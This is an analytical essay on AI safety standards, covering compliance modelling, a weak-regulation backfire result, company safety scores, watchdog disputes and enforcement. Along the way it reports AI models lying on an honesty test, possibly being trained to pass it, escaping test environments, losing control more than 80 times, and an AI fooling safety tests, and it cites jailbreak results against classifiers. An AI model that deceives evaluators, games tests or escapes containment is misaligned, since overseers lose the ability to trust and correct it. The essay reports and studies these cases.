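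The fifth company might well become riskier under the standard, since customers and engineers who dislike the precautions could move there. In this example, its yearly risk would have to rise from 2% to about 8.9% to cancel the gains at the other four. That margin is fairly comfortable, but it shrinks if the standard does less. If the standard cut the risk at the four companies only from 2% to 1.5%, the fifth would cancel the benefit by doubling its own risk to about 4%.

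*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models an irreversible loss of human control over AI, treats catastrophe as a hazard. The hazard rate is the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A total hazard of 0.12 over a year gives a probability of about 11%. Hazards are convenient because those of separate companies simply add, while their probabilities don't quite. The formula v × c × e therefore works for these risks as well, as long as it is read as the share of the hazard that the standard removes. In the invented case the standard covers all five companies, four-fifths of them comply, and it removes about nine-tenths of the hazard at each, so the total hazard falls by 72%. (That this matches the holdout's share of the remaining risk is a coincidence.)

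The paper cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control is 75% over a full-speed takeoff, the period when AI rapidly surpasses human ability. If a standard removed 72% of that hazard, the chance would fall to about 32%. That would be a large improvement, but few people would accept such a risk from any other industry.

The weakest part of this analysis is e, because nobody has measured how far safety research lowers the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats this as its central unknown, and the 2% and 0.2% above are made up. MichaelDickens, who wants an international ban on superintelligence until developers can prove it safe, thinks weak rules have only a small effect on extinction risk. Mandatory tests might catch a catastrophic problem, but an AI that could kill everyone could also fool the tests. If he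 is right and e is only 5%, four compliant companies out of five would lower the ten-year risk from about 64% to 62%. He still supports weak rules, which makes sense because cutting extinction risk by even one or two percentage points justifies a lot of compliance work.

The invented case also holds the risk constant, while the paper predicts that it will rise as models become more capable. It assumes that the four compliant companies' safeguards fail independently. If they all rely on the same test and there is a 10% chance that the test is worthless, the expected ten-year risk is about 29% rather than 25%.

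Delay has mixed effects too. Part of the hazard in the paper comes from having a capable model in use at all, since each month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Slower development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, so a standard that slows companies down without making their models safer could raise the total risk on the way to a given level of capability. Delay helps if researchers use the extra months to find better safeguards, which again depends on the number that nobody has measured.

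### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The calculations so far assume that nobody takes less care because someone else has to take more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) drop that assumption in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published their work in July 2026, and Yildirim (2026) covered it for Gizmodo under a headline much broader than the result, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*.

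Their model has two firms that build a product in turn. A general-purpose developer, such as OpenAI, trains a model. A specialist, such as a company that makes software for summarizing doctors' notes, adapts the model and takes it to market. In the simplest version both firms choose only how much safety to add, and a single number measures it:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for either firm or for both.
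2. The developer brings the model to safety level g, or gives up.
3. The specialist raises it to a final level s, which cannot be lower than g, or gives up. If either firm gives up, both earn nothing.
4. The product earns revenue of r × s. The developer gets a share d of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest.

Each firm wants the largest payoff, meaning its share of the revenue minus what it spent on safety:

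Developer's payoff = d × r × s − a × g²

Specialist's payoff = (1 − d) × r × s − b × (s − g)²

The numbers a and b determine how expensive safety is for each firm. Because of the squares, each further step in safety costs more than the one before.

Now let r, a and b all equal 1, and let the firms split the revenue equally. With no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, because beyond that point more safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer expects this and also finds it best to invest 0.25. The product's safety is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

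Suppose the regulator then sets a floor of 0.49 for the specialist alone, which the product already exceeds. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, leaving the specialist to either give up or do all the work itself. Reaching 0.49 from zero costs the specialist 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it carries on for a profit of 0.0049. The developer collects 0.245 without spending anything, more than the 0.1875 it earned before. The product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule.

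The developer couldn't have done this in an unregulated market, where no floor would have protected it from the consequences of investing nothing. The specialist would have stopped at 0.25, and the developer would have earned only 0.125.

Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor on the specialist backfires exactly when two conditions hold: the floor is below the safety level the firms would reach without it, and the developer earns more by leaving the specialist to just meet the floor than it would with no regulation. With the payoffs above, every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Floors just above 0.375 are the worst, because the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. The developer ignores floors below 0.375 because cutting back would lose it more revenue than it would save in spending.

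They also show that some floor will backfire however the firms divide the revenue, provided each gets a share. If the floor is just below the old safety level, the developer loses almost no revenue by cutting back to it but saves a meaningful amount of money. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer takes a larger share. In simulations with several standard models of bargaining, the problem remains even when the firms negotiate their shares after learning the floor.

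A floor above 0.5 on the specialist alone makes the product safer, though the developer still cuts back and the specialist can lose all its profit. High floors for both firms give the best results. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

| Rule | Developer brings safety to | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
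|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 0.6 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.2973 | 0 |
| Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Both firms do better under the high floors, but they need a regulator because they can't trust each other to keep a private deal. Suppose the developer kept its side of such a deal and invested 0.5. The specialist, which moves last, would add only its usual 0.25, bringing the total to 0.75. It would earn 0.3125, and the developer would earn 0.125. The developer expects this, so it never invests the 0.5. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

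If the floor is very high, the firms abandon the product. With these payoffs, that happens once the specialist's floor is above 2, four times the unregulated level, because no division of the work is then profitable for both firms. A strict enough safety standard therefore has the same effect as a moratorium on that one product.

### Whether frontier AI fits the model

The backfire result concerns rules that fall mainly on the companies that adapt AI. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues find that floors on the developer alone never backfire. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate frontier developers, so neither is the kind of law the result describes. A law that held hospitals and banks responsible for the AI they use, but placed no requirements on the companies that trained it, would be much closer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able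 to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to making restaurants inspect every ingredient without regulating large suppliers, which might then relax their own checks. He also says that the model does not measure any existing law.

SB 53 has a different weakness: it lets the developer pick its own floor. A profit-seeking developer would pick the level it had planned to reach anyway, so the floor changes nothing in the model. Any benefit would have to come from things the model leaves out, such as the risk of embarrassment when a company publishes a poor framework.

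The most important assumption is that the market rewards safety. In the simple version, revenue is proportional to safety, and in the later version, customers pay for both safety and performance. If customers paid nothing for safety, the firms would provide none without regulation, so no floor could make things worse. People who are cynical about AI companies therefore have less reason to worry that a floor will backfire in this way.

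Carmakers once doubted that their customers would pay for safety. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) recounts that Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 as part of a safety campaign that its executive Robert McNamara championed. The campaign gave Ford no competitive edge, and Henry Ford II reportedly complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." AI customers do care about some kinds of safety. A hospital will pay for software that doesn't invent symptoms, but it has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that the underlying model helps a stranger build a weapon, because nearly all of that damage would fall on other people. So partly followed rules seem more likely to backfire for everyday reliability than for catastrophic risks, where customers probably pay for little safety to begin with.

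The model also treats the specialist's work as a perfect substitute for the developer's. A software company can test whether its product summarizes notes accurately but, as Laufer acknowledges, it can't easily find vulnerabilities inherited from the base model. It can do even less about a model that escapes during the developer's internal tests. If the specialist can't make up for what the developer leaves undone, a developer that cuts back could do much more damage than the drop from 0.5 to 0.49 suggests.

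Finally, Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties and full compliance. Their weak rule sets too low a floor and covers the wrong firm, and poor compliance makes it worse. Suppose specialists ignore the 0.49 floor half the time, at random, and the developer knows it. With the same payoffs, the developer's best choice is to rely on the rule and cut back, bringing the model only to 0.125. The product then reaches 0.49 when the specialist complies and 0.375 when it doesn't, for an average of about 0.43.

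### More people behind the levee

A standard can make an activity safer and still increase the total harm if people respond by doing more of it or by taking fewer precautions of their own. The second response is called risk compensation, and the usual example is a driver who speeds because he is wearing a seat belt. Similarly, when engineers build a levee along an American river, the share of households behind it that buy flood insurance drops by about 20%. A false sense of safety explains only part of this drop, because a levee that meets federal standards can also change the price of insurance and end the requirement to buy it, and some homeowners need less insurance.

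Such a response does net harm only if activity grows enough to outweigh the drop in harm per unit of activity. If a standard removes 21% of the harm per unit, as in the scam example, activity would have to grow by about 27% to bring total harm back to where it started. If the standard removes 72%, activity would have to grow to more than three and a half times its old size. Growth in activity can therefore cancel out a weak standard much more easily than a strong one. With AI, the growth to watch for is in how many tasks people hand over to models and how much access they give them.

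Levees also encourage people to build. *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied this across the United States, using thousands of levee systems and about 70 years of land-use records. Because towns grow for many reasons, the study compared growth behind each levee with growth in the surrounding county, before and after construction. Building sped up more behind the levees. Their paper *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* explains that the pattern is clear only in the aggregate, and that in some counties growth slowed after the levee went up. The comparison still can't fully separate cause from effect, because a town that expects to grow has more reason to build a levee.

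UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports a good estimate of whether levees do more harm than good along one stretch of the Mississippi. Nicholas Pinter and his coauthors modeled floods of four sizes in the Sny Island levee district, with and without the levees, and included the chance that the levees fail. The levees prevent about $51 million a year in damage. Yet for up to a third of the homes behind them, the expected flood damage is higher than it would be with no levee. Levees stop the frequent small floods, but when one fails or water pours over the top, the result can be far worse than an ordinary flood. The Sny levees also push water onto neighboring areas, adding up to 8 feet to some floods in Hannibal, Missouri.

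The $51 million is a good argument for these levees, but because of the third of homes, we can't assume that everyone behind them is safer. AI standards could follow a similar pattern. Tests before release are likely to catch common failures and miss rare ones that nobody thought to test for. If companies see fewer common failures and therefore let models run power grids or write their own safety checks, a rare failure would do more damage than before.

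Pinter advises building levees around existing buildings that are close together and valuable. He approves of levees for downtown Sacramento but regards nearby Natomas as a mistake, because the levee there allowed developers to put billions of dollars' worth of new buildings on largely empty floodplain. The same distinction is useful for AI. A standard for models that hundreds of millions of people already use mostly protects people who would be exposed anyway. A safety certificate that persuades hospitals to start using an AI system they had been avoiding creates new exposure. That could still be worthwhile, since the system may help patients, but an assessment has to count the newly exposed patients as well as the drop in risk per patient.

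Rules that apply only inside a boundary can also leave people exposed just outside it. American flood rules apply inside a mapped floodplain, the land with a 1% chance of flooding in any year. *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* reports that a disproportionate share of the country's developed land, 24%, was in zones right next to that boundary by 2019. It projects that about 22% of new development through 2060 will be within 250 meters of the floodplain. People like to live near water, which may explain part of this pattern. Floods can extend past the boundary, so many of these buildings are in danger but aren't covered by the rules. AI laws that apply only above a fixed amount of computing similarly give developers a reason to train models just below that amount. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside SB 53, and it isn't obviously much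 safer than one trained with 10^26.

Exposure does not have to keep growing. Ding and colleagues found that the extra building behind American levees has declined over time, and suggest that laws limiting floodplain development contributed to the decline. A similar rule for AI could limit where companies may use a model even after it passes its tests.

In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if one of the conditions for the best possible outcome can't be met, meeting all the others isn't necessarily the next best thing. This result, which they called the theory of the second best, explains why fixing one problem at a time can go wrong. A monopoly that pollutes is the textbook case. It restricts output to keep prices high, which also limits pollution, so breaking it up can make the air dirtier if nobody can regulate the pollution.

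In the example of the five developers, suppose no government can reach the fifth. The 0.2% standard is the best one if it doesn't change how the fifth company behaves. But suppose the standard is so costly that customers move to the fifth company, which rushes to serve them, and its yearly risk rises from 2% to 10%. The total risk is then 10.7% a year, worse than the 9.6% with no standard. A milder standard that cuts the four companies' risk only to 0.5%, but drives no customers away, would bring the total down to 3.9%. Different numbers would favor the strict standard, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer mild rules. The regulator has to find out how many customers would leave.

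## How far AI companies follow their safety standards

The 60% coverage and 70% compliance in the scam example were only illustrations. For real AI standards, anyone with a list of signatories can work out both figures for the easiest duty, publishing a framework. For harder duties, such as testing a model thoroughly or holding it back, researchers mostly have to grade companies' own reports. They know least about how much harm the standards prevent when companies follow them.

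### Scores for companies' safety practices

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas, from current harms to plans for controlling much more capable AI. They used company documents, news reports, outside benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies did worse than in the previous edition, from winter 2025, and only Meta did better. The new edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use, so part of the drop may come from a harder test.

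The index covers some conduct, since it includes benchmark results that show how a company's models behave. But most of the evidence is what companies chose to disclose, and the institute had to assume that their official reports were true. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed that ban. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, though one indicator probably makes little difference to an overall grade.

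At the end of 2025, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed only the frameworks themselves. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may consider" something. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied its rivals' best clause on every criterion would have scored 54%.

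These scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not whether they keep those promises. A score of 18% means the company has promised roughly a fifth of what the researchers looked for, and it may keep all of those promises or none.

The frameworks are most specific about who decides whether to go ahead with a model and on what basis. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They are much vaguer about how much risk is too much, and no company reached 25% on defining this in terms that an outsider could check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists an intention to set up internal and external oversight as an element these policies share, but seven of the twelve companies offered nothing on internal audits of AI risk, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

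Two companies have made their frameworks easier to comply with. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In the August version, it dropped the promise of outside tests and wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI that could, for example, double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research. It now compares the pace with "historical rates" that it doesn't specify.

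Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their method. They checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. And ranking companies by their frameworks can give a different order from ranking them by their practices. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta described its threat scenarios in more detail. But the Future of Life Institute's panel, which considered much more than the frameworks, ranked Google DeepMind well above Meta.

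Researchers have also checked an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still protect its weights, because the scores reflect only public evidence. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so this is one of the hardest promises to check from outside.

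The basic test of whether a company followed the Seoul commitments is whether it published a framework. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve signatories that had published one and six that had not, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, 16 months after the deadline.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Framework score, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
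|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No framework | D− |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No framework | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No framework | F |

Seven of these nine companies signed, and five of the seven published a framework. Coverage is 78% and compliance is 71%, so 56% of the companies follow the standard. Counting companies probably understates the share of dangerous work that the standard reaches, because the five that published include the developers of the most capable models. But publishing is the easiest duty to meet, and nobody has a comparable figure for how many companies run the tests they describe or act on the results.

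### Disputed cases and the companies' replies

Watchdogs have compared particular models with the promises that covered them to try to find out how far companies keep those promises. The most active watchdog is the Midas Project. Gallagher describes several of its cases in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the project, which made the accusations, but she includes the companies' replies.

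On the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, Gallagher adds that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI found the policy ambiguous, but two outside commentators who read it, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, did not.

Google faced a similar complaint that month. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for harder reasoning. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own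 model card, a document reporting the model's abilities and test results. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. If she is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days before Google published its safety results.

xAI provides the clearest numerical case. In its August 2025 framework, the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher thinks this gets the risk backward, since a coding model that acts on its own may be harder to control than a chatbot. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, one point below the limit. The limit may have led xAI to train a more honest model, or xAI may have trained the model to do well on the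 test.

xAI had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had promised to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues note that the model's hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, a month later, no longer contained those thresholds.

OpenAI's second dispute with the Midas Project was about risk ratings the company had not published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported in September that the watchdog had alleged at least three breaches of SB 53 that year. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law, promising to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6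 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices correspond to legal requirements. OpenAI had been warning about loss of control all summer, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that danger.

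This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because anyone can look for the tiers in OpenAI's safety reports. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, which would weaken the allegation but might not refute it, since developers must also publish the results of their safety assessments before deployment, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as one violation. At the maximum of $1 million each, the penalty would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per model, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

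In most of these disputes, the company said that the rule did not apply to the model. OpenAI said the trigger for its safeguards required more autonomy, Google said the model was not new, and xAI said a coding model was exempt. Each reply was at least arguable, and each company was the first to judge whether the rule applied. These cases look more like gaps in coverage than the compliance failures the watchdogs called them, and a company can widen such gaps when it has a model ready to release.

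A handful of disputes isn't enough to calculate a compliance rate. The Midas Project looks for breaches and doesn't report how many releases it checked without finding one. Its method also favors companies that publish little, since a company like Mistral, which never wrote a framework, can't be found in breach of one. Breaches inside a company stay hidden unless someone leaks them or the company admits them. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a model escaping its test environment, and KQED cautioned that the others' silence didn't mean it hadn't happened to them. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, has since listed Meta among the companies that disclosed unauthorized access by their models.

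### Enforcement up to December 2026

State officials haven't been able to see much more than the watchdogs. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". At the same hearing, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for one. In the office's view, then, OpenAI did not breach the law by not reporting the attack to it. Later in August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or under evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

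OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, only partial access to investigate the attack. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, which are the questions that someone checking compliance would most want to answer.

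California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has more power to demand answers. On October 1 his office served a subpoena on OpenAI while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued OpenAI on November 16. In the complaint, the office alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The office also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

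OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and that the suit singled it out for something every major laboratory had run into, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Neither of the suit's two claims is brought under SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI companies, the total would be $400,000, but a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. The state is also asking for court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models, and these would probably matter more to OpenAI than the fines.

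As far as is publicly known, California had not fined any developer under SB 53 by early December 2026. The lack of fines is weak evidence that developers comply, because the law was only eleven months old and state lawyers had trouble getting information even about a widely known attack.

The most forceful government action of the year also relied on a law not written for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, days after its public release. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Officials could evidently stop a release without relying on a frontier safety framework.

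### What companies do differently

The standards have changed what companies publish. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all released new or updated frameworks that were fuller than before. The Future of Life Institute found that some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law instead of submitting its existing Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. This partly fits MichaelDickens's worry that companies would respond to a binding law with a toothless framework, though Anthropic kept the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

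It is harder to find a case where a company adopted a safeguard because a standard required it and someone then measured the safeguard's effect. The best example comes from Anthropic's voluntary policy, which called for stronger protections once a model might substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic decided it could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4 and released the model with those protections. They included classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones.

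Anthropic's researchers had already tested a version of these. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts against an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused only slightly more harmless requests, but running it took 23.7% more computing power. When Anthropic invited the public to try to break the system, four people got through all eight levels within days.

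The 95% is a large effect, but it applies to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can ban an account that keeps trying, so a persistent attacker's real chance could be much lower. The test was also run on an older model than the one that triggered the policy. It measured how many answers were blocked, and nobody measured whether fewer people made progress toward a weapon.

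Classifiers also protect a model only while it stays on the company's servers, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Their value therefore depends on security, where companies have promised less. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a review of several companies' plans, found that Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, the second-highest of five security levels, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. xAI had said nothing about future security. The review predicted that companies would probably abandon their more expensive plans, which their policies explicitly allow.

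A safeguard built into a model stays with its weights. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The Next Web, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal canceled about a sixth of what would have been a 57.5-point increase.

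Moonshot is not a Seoul signatory, and none of the standards described here required it to do this. A rule requiring it would have had a fairly small effect, at least on this test. The 9.5 points might still matter if the tasks the model could no longer do were the most dangerous ones. They would matter less if attackers could restore the missing knowledge with some extra training, which is possible because Moonshot let anyone download the weights.

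| Safeguard | Did a standard call for it? | Measured result | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | Yes, the company's own policy | Successful attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Persistent attackers, stolen weights, actual weapons |
| Moonshot's removal of training data | No | Hacking score fell from 90.5% to 81% | Later retraining, actual cyberattacks |

### How much harm the standards have prevented

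None of these results measures how much harm the standards prevented. Estimating that would require knowing what companies would have done without the standards, and how attackers and AI models would have responded.

Companies would have taken some of the same precautions anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote frameworks before any law required them, and a company whose model helped with a massacre would face lawsuits and lose customers. Anthropic's written policy and the beliefs of the people who wrote it both favored using classifiers, so their effects are hard to separate. The effects of laws are only a little easier to study. New York's and Illinois' laws take effect a year after California's, which would normally allow a comparison between states, but developers mostly sell the same models in all three, so there is no similar group of frontier models unaffected by the laws.

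Even when a safeguard clearly blocks a request, the person may turn to another model. A would-be hacker whom Claude refuses can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. If half the people who would have done harm get equally good help from another model, the safeguard loses half its benefit. Companies can count refused requests, but they usually can't tell a criminal from a student or a safety researcher, let alone find out what the person did next.

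A standard's effect on rare catastrophes is even harder to measure, because their absence is weak evidence that the standard works. In the earlier example, a standard cuts one company's yearly risk from 2% to 0.2%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is 98% if the standard does nothing and 99.8% if it works, so one such year barely helps distinguish between the two. It would take about 38 such years at one company, or nearly eight at five companies, before the record was twice as likely under a working standard as under a useless one.

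Counts of smaller incidents would give an answer sooner if companies reported them consistently. At present, a rise in reported incidents could mean that models are getting more dangerous, that companies are running more models, or that companies are looking harder for incidents and disclosing more of them. The 80 losses of control at OpenAI became known under pressure from an investigation. A company may report no incidents because it had none or because it didn't check.

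People disagree about what a stricter law would have changed, even in the case of the Hugging Face attack, which investigators have studied closely. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local he believes the bill would have covered the incident. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said it would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take more measures against losses of control. They may well be right that someone outside OpenAI would have known more. But the irregularities appeared in May, only about two months before the attack in July, and a yearly audit could easily have missed the irregularities.

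The evidence shows that safety standards have changed some of what AI companies do. A voluntary policy led Anthropic to deploy classifiers that stopped most attacks in a test, and laws have led several companies to publish more about how they manage risk. The evidence is too weak to estimate how many lives the standards have saved, or to tell whether they have lowered the chance of a catastrophe by a lot or hardly at all. Regulators could reduce this uncertainty by requiring developers to test each model with and without its main safeguards and publish both results, as Moonshot did for its hacking score.

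## How safety standards can weaken demands for a moratorium

Nobody yet knows how much harm AI safety standards prevent, so a campaigner for a moratorium has good reason to ask whether they weaken support for one. The usual fear is preemption, in which adopting a weaker rule first prevents a stronger one. Lawyers use the same word when a federal law overrides state laws, as the original text of the FRONTIER Act would have done. Preemption in the broader sense usually happens without a legal provision of that kind, because the weaker rule changes what people are willing to fight for.

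### How a campaign loses support

Some people will stop worrying. A voter who hears that California has passed an AI safety law may assume that inspectors now test the models, though none routinely do. Wasserstrom feared that people would tolerate the killing that remained in a sanitized war, whereas this voter tolerates no more danger than before but thinks there is less of it. This happens only if the voter knows about the law and overrates it.

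A weak rule can also split a coalition. People who want a moratorium often campaign alongside people who would settle for less, and a standard gives the second group a reason to stop campaigning. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, suggests that this group is large. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. Only a third as many, 21%, chose the ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Similarly, 57% would ban local data centers if the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the alternative came with safeguards.

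These figures probably exaggerate the danger. Respondents could choose only one option, and a voter who prefers standards to a ban may still want a ban after the standards pass. The standards in the question also had to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control, which is far more than SB 53 requires. 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That is close to a moratorium with a condition for lifting it, so many who rejected a "ban" might accept a halt described differently.

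Organizations can leave a coalition too. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* models a cooperative activist and a confrontational one dealing with two firms, one of which regulates itself. It draws on sociologists' idea of the radical flank effect, in which the presence of radicals changes how well moderates do. In AI, the cooperative activists include researchers who evaluate models before release. They depend on companies for access, which they could lose by calling for those companies to stop.

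Legislators can also respond to worried constituents by pointing to a vote for SB 53, whether or not the law does much. Supporters of a stricter bill then have to show that the first law failed, which is hard when the incident reports are confidential. New York's new AI office will get its money from the large developers it oversees, so a long halt that ruined them would also threaten its budget. Its staff may not oppose a halt, but they are unlikely to be the first to propose one.

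Safety standards can give developers legitimacy. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering and loosened their meaning. In engineering, a society first decides how much risk it will accept, and then engineers show that a system stays below that level. Khlaaf and West think AI developers now make that decision themselves, which gives them "a veneer of safety" that no elected body has approved. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but their criticism applies to any law that lets a developer choose its own thresholds.

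West made a related charge in the AI Now Institute's *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI*. She noted that OpenAI asked for rules on artificial general intelligence or on models above some threshold, which would exempt the products it was already selling. On this view, companies support some rules to avoid stricter ones. Other critics say the same of companies' own frameworks. The motive is hard to prove, because a company that sincerely feared only the most powerful models would ask for the same rules.

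Effective safety work can also weaken a campaign for a moratorium by preventing small accidents that would have alarmed people. Suppose frontier AI causes five minor but frightening accidents a year, and each has a 10% chance of setting off a moratorium. The chance of a moratorium that year is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. A standard that prevents four of the five accidents cuts it to 10%. If the standard lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe only from 2% to 1.9%, it removes most of the warnings while leaving the danger almost unchanged. If it is equally effective at preventing catastrophes, people need the warnings much less.

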